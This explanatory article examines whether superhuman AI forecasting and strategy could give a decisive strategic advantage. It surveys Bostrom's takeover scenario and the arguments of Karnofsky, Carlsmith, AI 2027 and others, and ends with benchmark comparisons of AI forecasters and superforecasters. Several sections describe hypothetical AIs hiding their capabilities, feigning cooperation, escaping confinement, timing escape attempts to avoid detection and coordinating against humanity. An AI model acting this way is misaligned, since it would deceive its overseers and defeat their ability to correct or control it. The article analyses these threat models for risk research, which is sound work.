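# Superhuman forecasting and strategizing as a route to decisive strategic advantage

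## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and how prediction is supposed to give one

Superhuman forecasting and strategizing are hypothetical abilities of an AI system to predict political, military and economic events, and to plan around those predictions, far better than any person or organisation can. Some writers on AI risk argue that whoever held such abilities could outmanoeuvre every rival and end up in control of the world. This argument is part of a wider debate about how advanced AI might concentrate power, which also covers new weapons, hacking and the automation of research. Unlike those other routes, this one needs no invention beyond the AI itself, because the holder would win by using ordinary money, machines and people better than anyone else does.

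The debate's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 5 defines it as a lead in technology or other capabilities large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The definition can cover skill in planning as well as weapons. In that chapter, Bostrom mostly considers whether one AI project could go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it before any competitor got close. Speed matters only because it widens the gap between the leader and the rest. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group summary of the chapter, lists other factors that affect this gap, including how fast ideas spread and whether a government confiscates the leader's gains.

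### What counts as decisive

Whether a technology gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage depends on the holder's circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now. Dominating enemies is also harder than destroying them. A government with a few hundred nuclear missiles can destroy its enemies and still be unable to control them, because they can destroy it in return.

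Two later works try to make the definition more precise. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a very demanding standard, requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires only that the holder be able to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues to develop, reasoning that such an actor will eventually dominate. The stricter definition shows why foresight might matter so much. An actor that can predict its opponents' moves needs countermeasures only against those moves, rather than against everything they could do.

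An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one, but it did not take over the world. Human organisations may hold back because they dislike large gambles, have moral limits or cannot foresee how a seizure of power would turn out, or because the plotters fear that they will betray one another. Pimpale would include willingness in the definition, since a weapon that its owner would never use gives little control over anyone. Bostrom's usage leaves it out, which at least lets us consider capability first. Capability can be hard to judge even after the fact. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one commenter thought that a country without scruples could have taken over the world with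 the early American bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

Many forms of dominance are not decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the gains a state might get from AI-built weapons into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue adversaries, but their nuclear deterrent still works. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can overcome that deterrent and decide its adversaries' fate. Only the monopoly is decisive in Bostrom's sense. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines a lower level, a "major strategic advantage", as enough to threaten a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people, whether or not the holder could rule afterwards.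 A company that leads its market, or a state that wins most of its disputes, may have neither a major nor a decisive strategic advantage.

Very capable AI doesn't have to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage either. Grace points out that the copies of one AI program might together outproduce all of humanity and still serve thousands of owners with different aims. Most technologies end up serving many owners in this way.

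An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to build a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom allows that this agency could be a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A decisive strategic advantage belongs to one actor among several, whereas a singleton is a condition of the whole world and can arise without a conqueror, by agreement or gradual convergence.

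### Who might hold it

Three kinds of actor appear in the arguments: an AI system acting for itself, a company, and a state. Their starting positions differ greatly.

An AI system acting for itself would legally own almost nothing at first, and it would run on computers whose owners could switch it off. It would have to earn, steal or borrow whatever it needed, or persuade people to act for it. But unlike the members of a human conspiracy, its parts need not have interests of their own, so a competitor would have no disgruntled staff to bribe. Bostrom thinks this would make long-term plans easier to keep secret.

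A company has money, engineers, data centres and the AI model, and it can act in the open. But it has no army, and it is subject to a government that can tax it, break it up or nationalise it. It is also small. In a guest passage in Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter objected that this target is too high, because controlling the world's armies would be enough, and armies are only a small part of the world economy. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

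States start with the most resources, including armed forces, tax revenue and intelligence services, and they can take over companies on their own soil. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the stock of advanced AI chips to become a main measure of a state's power, since a country with enough chips can run AI workers in place of human ones. But rival states, some of them with nuclear weapons, can sabotage a state's data centres if they fear what it is building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a country racing to superintelligence would probably be seeking a military advantage big enough to take over the world. It opposes this strategy, partly because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, in which case the state might not hold the advantage it built.

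The three cases can therefore overlap. Sotala describes a scenario in which Google lets an AI adviser guide its product launches and strategy. The advice works, the company grows too powerful for society to stop, and code written by the adviser quietly sabotages other AI projects until Google is the dominant power in the world. The company nominally holds the advantage, but it is unclear whether anyone there could still overrule the adviser.

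### What it means to forecast well

A forecast here means a probability assigned to a precise question with a deadline, such as a 70% chance that a certain government will fall before June. A single forecast can hardly be judged right or wrong, because even if the government survives, the forecaster gave that a 30% chance. Skill can be judged only over many questions, and it has two parts.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is not very useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives higher chances of rain on the days when it rains than on the days when it doesn't.

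The Brier score rewards both. It takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it after more than half a century of dispute over how to grade weather forecasts. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and square it. The score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. For an event that happens:

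- a forecast of 70% scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09;
- a forecast of 90% scores (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01.

Confidence pays when it is right. When the event does not happen, the same two forecasts score 0.49 and 0.81. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25, a useful mark for "knows nothing". (Brier's original formula adds up the errors on both "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same version.)

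The squaring has a purpose. Suppose that the best probability anyone could give on the available information is p, and the forecaster states f. The score to expect is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when f equals p, so overconfidence and underconfidence both worsen the score. If p is 0.7, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. The second part doesn't depend on the forecast. A superhuman forecaster can therefore gain an advantage over its rivals by bringing f closer to p, or by finding information that moves p towards 0 or 1.

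Some people are consistently much better at forecasting than others. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which teams put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions, most of them looking a few months to a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years of the tournament. Individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time. It correlated with intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and with conditions an organiser can provide, such as training in probability and a team to discuss questions with.

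Each year the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. The word now means a person whose probability forecasts have repeatedly proved much more accurate than those of most others. One good year isn't enough, because in any large group a few people will do well by luck and then do worse later. The superforecasters mostly stayed accurate. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy held up for two years running across a wide range of topics, and according to the research group AI Impacts, about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. AI Impacts also reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, which amounts to 200 days of extra warning for anyone in a contest.

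An AI forecaster, usually a language model with search tools, gives the same kind of probabilities as human forecasters, so the two can be compared using the same score.

### From knowing to winning

Bostrom groups forecasting and planning under a single "strategizing superpower", but they are separable. Forecasting is estimating what will happen, and strategizing is deciding what to do about it. Execution comes after both and is getting people and machines to carry out the decision.

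In 1961 the CIA planned to topple Fidel Castro by landing a small army of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". According to AI Impacts' retelling of the story from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, the man who wrote those words meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy took them to be much better, so he made his decision without the real forecast. Even if he had known the odds, he would still have had to judge whether a different plan, or no plan, would serve him better, which is harder than judging whether this one would work. The best plan would still have depended on ships, aircraft and soldiers.

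The argument is that a sufficiently good forecasting system could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage through gains that build on each other. A company might foresee a chip shortage and buy early, then see which competitor is about to run out of cash and hire its engineers. It might also know which law will pass and have its factory in the right country. No single move is remarkable, but each leaves the company a little richer, and the money buys more computing power and better information, which improve the next forecasts. To outsiders, this looks like good management or luck. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which work as threats, from covert ones, which lose their value once others know of them. Foresight would be largely covert, so rivals might see no reason to unite against its owner until they were too weak to stop it.

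For the story to end in a decisive strategic advantage, five things have to be true.

1. On the questions that matter for power, the holder's forecasts are more accurate than those of its rivals.
2. The holder builds plans on those forecasts that are better than the plans it would otherwise have made.
3. The plans survive opponents who are trying to defeat them and who may have AI of their own.
4. Success brings gains in money or force, beyond the satisfaction of having been right.
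5. The lead lasts long enough for those gains to add up to something decisive.

The last condition is easy to underestimate. An actor whose strength relative to everyone else doubled every year would need more than thirteen years to achieve the 10,000-fold increase in Christiano's estimate. An actor that starts out stronger needs less time, which is one reason the same forecasting system might be far more useful to a great power than to a start-up.

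This route works only if all five conditions are met, so the argument for it can be weaker than any of its parts. To take a made-up figure, if each condition had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all five would be about one in three.

A state could also gain a strategic monopoly without superhuman forecasting, through a working missile defence or sensors that find every submarine. An AI system could rely on hacking or mass persuasion instead. Sotala argues that a system can be dangerous without being superhuman at everything, as long as it is superhuman at one thing that is enough by itself, and that several such abilities may exist. A forecaster too weak to give a decisive advantage by itself might still help with one of these other routes, for example by estimating how long the owner of a new weapon has before rivals catch up.

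## Strategic skill in analyses of AI takeover

Most accounts of how an AI might take over the world give strategic skill some part in the story, but they differ over how large that part is. Bostrom gave the skill a name in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, where he considers whether a superintelligent program that wanted to control the world could manage it. General measures of intelligence don't help much here. If somebody showed that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we still wouldn't know what it could do. So Bostrom lists six tasks that matter for power, and says that a system has a "superpower" if it does one of them well enough:

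- intelligence amplification, or improving AI systems, including itself;
- strategizing, or planning, forecasting and setting priorities so as to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition;
- social manipulation, or persuading people, organisations and states to help;
- hacking, which could bring in money and computing power or give control of infrastructure and military robots;
- technology research, which could produce weapons and surveillance systems;
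- economic productivity, or doing intellectual work that earns enough to buy influence, services and hardware.

Strategizing in this sense covers three of the five conditions for a decisive strategic advantage: forecasting more accurately than rivals, basing plans on those forecasts, and making plans that hold up against intelligent opponents. A system with the strategizing superpower meets all three by definition, so the hard question is whether anyone could build one.

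The superpowers are also relative, so a system has the strategizing superpower only if its skill is high compared with that of its strategic rivals. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, Bostrom sets a stricter standard, requiring the system to substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of the world. He concludes that at most one agent can have a given superpower at any time. A forecasting system far better than any human would therefore not give its owner the strategizing superpower if several rivals had systems just as good.

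Bostrom argues that an AI could use one superpower to acquire others. Intelligence amplification is the clearest case, since a system that can redesign its own mind can add whatever skills it lacks. An AI skilled at strategizing would have to act less directly. In Bostrom's example, it manoeuvres itself into a position where human programmers and researchers choose to focus on improving it. A company's planning system might, for instance, give such profitable advice that the company spends most of its research budget on upgrading the system.

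Later in the chapter, Bostrom says that a system with the strategizing and social manipulation superpowers could gain all six. But he is describing a system that has no competitors and can take as long as it likes. With competitors, a ten-year plan can fail because someone else's system improves faster in the meantime. Bostrom is also unsure whether an AI could have only some of the superpowers for long, because building a machine with even one might require solving the whole problem of general intelligence. An AI that is superhuman only at strategizing may therefore never exist.

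### The stages of Bostrom's takeover scenario

Bostrom's scenario has four phases, and strategy matters mainly in the third. In the "pre-criticality" phase, researchers build an AI that can improve its own intelligence, though at first they do most of the work. In the "recursive self-improvement" phase, the AI becomes better at designing AI than the researchers are. Each improvement helps it find the next, and its abilities rise very quickly. The AI gains its strategic skill through this process and doesn't need it beforehand. By the end of the phase, it has all six superpowers.

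In the next stage, "covert preparation", the AI makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become, and pretends to be cooperative. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it hacks its way out or persuades its guards to connect it to the internet. It then gathers money, computing power and human helpers. Strategic skill determines what the AI hides, whom it approaches and how long it waits.

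Bostrom assumes that the AI will not adopt a plan that people today can see would fail. In an endnote, he allows that it might take a gamble with a high chance of failure, as long as it estimated the odds without bias and had not overlooked a better gamble that people could think of. So even in this scenario, the AI may need good probability estimates to decide between acting now and waiting.

The last phase, "overt implementation", begins when the AI no longer needs secrecy. In the main version, it strikes with a weapon it has already invented and spread around the world, such as tiny self-copying machines that produce nerve gas. The success of the strike depends mostly on technology research. Bostrom also briefly mentions takeovers by hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets, biasing the flow of information or hacking existing weapons, but remarks that these may be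 needlessly slow for an AI that could build its own machinery at molecular speed. Except for the hacking, these methods are the closest the chapter comes to winning by strategy alone.

### Taking superior strategy away

One way to test how much a takeover scenario depends on strategic skill is to ask whether the takeover could still work if the AI planned no better than capable people but kept its other abilities. The reverse test is whether it could work if the AI had superhuman strategic skill but no advantage in technology, hacking or numbers.

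The most detailed example in Bostrom's chapter, taken from a 2008 paper by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, requires no superior strategic skill. An AI learns to design proteins that do specific jobs, and emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better machines until the AI has advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom points out that a human thought of this plan, so an AI would need only human-level strategizing to do the same. Finding a gullible person on the internet is something ordinary swindlers already do. Only the biochemistry and the engineering that follows are superhuman, and without them the plan would fail at the first step, whatever the AI's strategic skill.

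In the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky accepts that an AI with Bostrom's superpowers could defeat humanity, but argues that AIs about as capable as people, without superhuman abilities, could do it too because there could be so many of them. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that the first system able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer arrives around 2036. The computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

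The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If a copy needed ten times as much as Karnofsky assumed, the same computers would run only tens of millions of copies, though that would still be a very large organisation.

The AIs Karnofsky describes plan in familiar ways that require competence and patience but no special forecasting ability. Like people preparing a revolution, they avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail and wait until they can act together. They recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them. They might also use a company's computers as a headquarters while making the machines appear to be doing the company's work.

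The scenario does require the AIs to coordinate. Karnofsky assumes that they will work together against humanity and sets aside why they would. When critics object that many companies and governments will have AI and will balance one another, he replies, correctly, that a balance among owners offers no protection if the AIs side with each other. But if the hundreds of millions of copies work separately for their many owners, his argument loses most of its force. In his scenario, then, the AIs' main advantage over human conspirators would be unity rather than foresight.

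*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, distinguishes strategic skill from "strategic awareness". It counts skill at business, military or political strategy as one of several "advanced capabilities", alongside scientific research, engineering, hacking and persuasion. An AI system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of such tasks, which need not include strategy. Strategic awareness is an understanding of what would follow from gaining or losing power. A system has it if it can work out, roughly as well as a person could, what more computing power would let it do or how an attempt to resist being switched off would turn out. Carlsmith's argument requires strategic awareness but not superhuman strategic skill, so it also applies to an AI that is brilliant at hacking or science but has only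 an ordinary grasp of politics.

Carlsmith also lists eleven factors that affect whether an AI's attempt to gain power succeeds, from secrecy and money to computing power and the capacity for destruction. Strategy is not on the list, but it comes up in his discussion of "warning shots", early and clumsy bids for power that people notice and correct. A system better at predicting which attempts people would detect will make fewer attempts that fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI could copy itself to outside computers with a 60% chance of detection. An AI that put the chance at 10% would probably try, and would more likely than not be caught. A better forecaster would wait for a safer opportunity. Carlsmith warns that people might then see fewer incidents and wrongly conclude that they had fixed the problem.

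In this account, strategic skill makes an AI's other capabilities more effective. It makes a capable system harder to catch but doesn't supply the computers, money or weapons the system would use. Carlsmith doesn't think even a strategically skilled system would be certain to succeed. Serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and people would have their own AI tools for spotting trouble. An AI that outperforms the best individual might still lose to the best organisations with the best equipment.

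*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, gives strategy a similar role but introduces it late. The story begins with the automation of research. By mid-2027, AI agents do most of the research and development at a fictional company, OpenBrain, making its progress ten times faster. They eventually produce Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. In "Race", one of the two endings, a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity by 2030 with a newly developed weapon.

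AI 2027 uses strategic skill to explain how an AI with a lead in research gets permission to build things. Before any weapon is used, a successor to Agent-4 gains the trust of American leaders with excellent advice, and rivalry with China persuades them to let it build up a robot economy. Without superhuman strategy, the AI would still have its research lead, but it would have to rely on human-level deceit during the years in which people could shut it down. Strategic skill alone might make it the most influential adviser in the world, but it would still have no factories or weapons of its own.

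*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the research organisation RAND, starts from the physical means of destruction instead. The Sociable reports that the researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and harmful geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate). They judged that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but that it could do great damage if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

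A skilled strategist would try to obtain the access and authority that RAND treats as conditions for human extinction, and would need to conceal its purpose while doing so. But planning doesn't change how many people a pathogen can kill, and killing everyone would still be difficult. The RAND study is also less informative about control than about extinction. An AI or a government seeking a decisive strategic advantage could leave almost everyone alive, and might need them to keep working.

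### Leaving only strategy

Of these works, *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the most weight on strategy. It argues that popular milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" are poor guides to when humanity loses control, because they include many abilities that don't matter. For example, an AI that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay someone who can. The post proposes watching instead for "strategically superhuman agents", meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at taking strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills, which leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen have, include predicting and persuading people and groups, building coalitions, and making plans that last for years and adapt as circumstances change.

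The post claims that AI agents won't pose existential risks before they reach human-level strategic skill, but probably will soon afterwards. If anyone then builds a strategically superhuman agent whose goals conflict with ours and whose abilities nobody can limit, humans become "more like pawns than players". Strategic skill therefore seems sufficient for a takeover on this view. The post's view is also compatible with Karnofsky's scenario, since his AIs plan about as well as people do.

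One commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop, with little money, would achieve very little. The author replied that such an agent would not count as strategically superhuman. The term covers what an agent can do in its situation, so it includes having the resources to compete with the most capable human groups. This answers the objection, but it also means that the second half of the removal test can't be applied to the definition, because an agent that loses its money, computers and helpers is no longer strategically superhuman. The post therefore doesn't show that foresight and planning would be enough for an agent that started with nothing.

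The commenter accepted that an AI with better strategy than humans and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage, but that sum is small compared with the world economy. Bostrom notes that a specialised AI earning its owners several billion dollars a year would still bring in about 10,000 times less than the rest of the world economy.

Another commenter asked what happens when people use AI to improve their own strategy, which would raise the standard set by the best human groups. The post's author agreed that people might in principle stay ahead this way, but didn't expect it, because AI agents could use most of the same tools, except for improvements to people themselves, such as brain implants or genetic enhancement. Much depends on who gets the best tools first and whether people's tools are trustworthy.

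In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally that a sufficiently intelligent AI will find some way to get technology, money and helpers. On this view, taking these away at the start only delays it. They describe intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world, which is close to forecasting and strategizing. They compare humanity to a person playing chess against a powerful computer program, where it is easy to predict that the program will win even though nobody can predict its exact moves.

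However, the comparison assumes a fair starting position. Chess players start with the same pieces and see the whole board, whereas an AI at the start of a takeover would have few resources and incomplete information. A chess program left with a king and one pawn would lose to most amateurs with a full set. The real world may also be too chaotic for anyone to plan many moves ahead. In the story Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate their argument, the AI doesn't rely on planning alone, but also steals a copy of itself, earns money and gets people to help it make a pathogen. They argue that very great general intelligence, including the ability to invent things, would be enough for a takeover, and don't try to show that strategic skill alone would be.

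Readers of The Argument, an online magazine, disagreed about the same step. One thought it obvious that machines vastly smarter than people could outsmart them. Another replied that being a better planner is not the same as getting your way, and gave academics as an example.

*Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary of the chapter on superpowers in Bostrom's book, quotes a similar doubt from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans their dominance over other animals, so a much larger one could make an AI extremely powerful. Davis points out that much bigger increases in brain size came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might have no more control over humans than an elephant has over mice, even though the elephant is much cleverer.

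In the discussion under Grace's summary, one commenter attributed most of the growth in human power over the past 20,000 years to accumulated knowledge and tools, since human intelligence had changed too little to explain it. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet in a way chimpanzees never did. They can both be right, because intelligence may have let humans start accumulating knowledge, which then produced most of the later growth in their power. A present-day AI would start with much of that knowledge, but billions of people already have it too, along with their own institutions and machines.

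An AI with strategic skill and little else would therefore have to get people to lend it their power. Carlsmith shows how this might happen with a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can produce vaccines and highly effective political and military plans. Some people will use the chimpanzees to win elections or beat competitors, and those who refuse will start to lose. The chimpanzees gain influence because their advice is good, without having to escape. AI advisers could gain influence in the same way, although human users might take most of the benefit.

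Visible success could also provoke a reaction. Another of Grace's commenters worried about an AI that was superhuman only at finance or war and worked inside an ordinary hedge fund or army, where nobody would try to stop it until it was too late. A sceptic replied that if one trader came to dominate the markets, the world would close the stock exchanges. A good strategist would foresee this and limit its gains, but its power would then grow more slowly.

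An AI might accept slow growth if it could wait. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that most takeover stories focus on sudden attacks and overlook the advantage an AI would have in long-term planning because it doesn't age. Such an AI could behave well for decades while people came to depend on it. It might then need less of the technological superiority in Bostrom's scenario, because it could let humans build the factories and robots it needed.

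But waiting is risky even for an AI that doesn't age. Its owners may replace it with a newer model, and other AI systems may overtake it. Carlsmith notes that people can also get better at detecting bad behaviour while an AI gets better at avoiding detection. To carry out a plan that takes thirty years, an AI must keep its strategic lead for thirty years, or at least become secure enough that losing the lead wouldn't stop it.

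## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

Forecasting is the part of strategic skill that researchers can measure most easily. Two organisations regularly test AI forecasters against the best humans. In mid-2025 the humans were still clearly ahead, but by the end of 2026 the difference was barely detectable in the tests.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters rely on a "scaffold", a program that takes a language model through a set research routine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, outlines the routine of the system then at the top of the institute's rankings, which comes from the company Cassi AI:

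1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves up-to-date information.
3. It filters out whatever is irrelevant or too old.
4. Several language models make forecasts from what remains.
5. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

To forecast whether a government will fall before June, an AI forecaster might look up the size of the government's majority, the date of the next confidence vote and how often similar governments have fallen.

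Much simpler systems can work too. The forecasting website Metaculus runs its own AI forecasters, which it calls bots, with a prompt of about thirty lines. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reprints the prompt, which gives the model a news summary and tells it to write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a "no" and one that leads to a "yes". It also reminds the model to lean towards the status quo, because most things change slowly. The bot runs the prompt five times and combines the answers. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot of this kind came second out of 96 in Metaculus' bot tournament. By spring 2026 the best one came only 18th out of 173, because other bot makers had learned to get better results from their scaffolds.

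Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, although it can't make up for a weak model. Winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others. Most winners also combined several forecasts, corrected the result for habitual over- or underconfidence, and capped extreme probabilities. More reasoning also helps. Metaculus entered eight models in both a standard version and one set to reason harder, and all eight scored higher when set to reason harder.

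AI forecasting systems are fast and cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would get half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. After five minutes, and at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its main reason was that many unlikely things would all have to happen, since more than 200 viruses cause colds and few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. A competing system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. All three could be wrong in the same way, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

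Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says a team of human superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Their cost and slowness compared with AI matter most to organisations with many questions. A co-director of RAND's forecasting programme, quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), thought human forecasters would need months to produce even a first forecast on everything RAND wants to follow.

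In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, says he thinks a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. De Neufville used to think that poor judgement would hold AI back. He now suspects that human forecasters often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, and an AI doesn't need that shortcut. The systems still can't open some web pages, and they are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections, though people also make these last three mistakes.

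### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, uses only questions about the future, so models can't have learned the answers in training. Each round has 250 "dataset questions" and 250 "market questions". A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict data. The market questions come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. Market questions are more often about one-off events, and the institute considers them the better test of human-like judgement.

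Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. AI systems have since answered thousands of different ones, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. For a market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A score below zero means the forecaster beat the market. If the market gave an event 70%, a forecaster gave it 80%, and it happened, their squared errors would be 0.09 and 0.04, and the forecaster's adjusted score would be −0.05. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates from the public data that the superforecasters' average adjusted score was −0.0173. Their Brier score was 0.083 on the 57 market questions that now have answers, against 0.100 for the market.

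The public rankings convert these results to a "Brier Index" from 0 to 100, using the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters had a modest lead over the best language model, GPT-4.5. In spring 2026 the superforecasters still led on market questions, with an index score of 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May, and on 29 June Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on market questions. By August it led on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' index had fallen almost five points since April even though their forecasts hadn't changed,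 because the index also depends on how hard the whole pool of market questions is, so only scores from the same day are comparable.

For the overall ranking, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one it saw if an AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This probability, the p-value, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, so the institute described all four systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This does not show that they are equal, because a p-value of 0.14 would not be surprising if the superforecasters were a little better. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

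Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed that AI had even matched superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with date from July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news comes in. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment also thought that some market questions needed little judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

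The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with age. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. However, the design partly favors the humans. As a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement pointed out, the human score is for a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of its individual members. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters happened to get questions on which the market was unusually easy or hard to beat. Correcting for this moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But no reanalysis can show how well the superforecasters would have done if they had been able to talk to each other and update their forecasts.

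### Contests against live opponents

Metaculus's FutureEval series comes much closer to the test Good Judgment wants. Each season, ten professional forecasters with excellent records answer about a hundred of the questions given to the bots, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and can't see what the professionals think.

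Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions, which the professionals don't answer. A bot that gets onto the team through a lucky run therefore carries none of that luck into the comparison. Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. For an event that happens, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

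A negative average means that the professionals were more accurate than the bots. The third column below converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 80%. For example, a score of about −1.3 converts to 79%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 80% | Statistically significant win for professionals |
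|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 65.5% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% | No |
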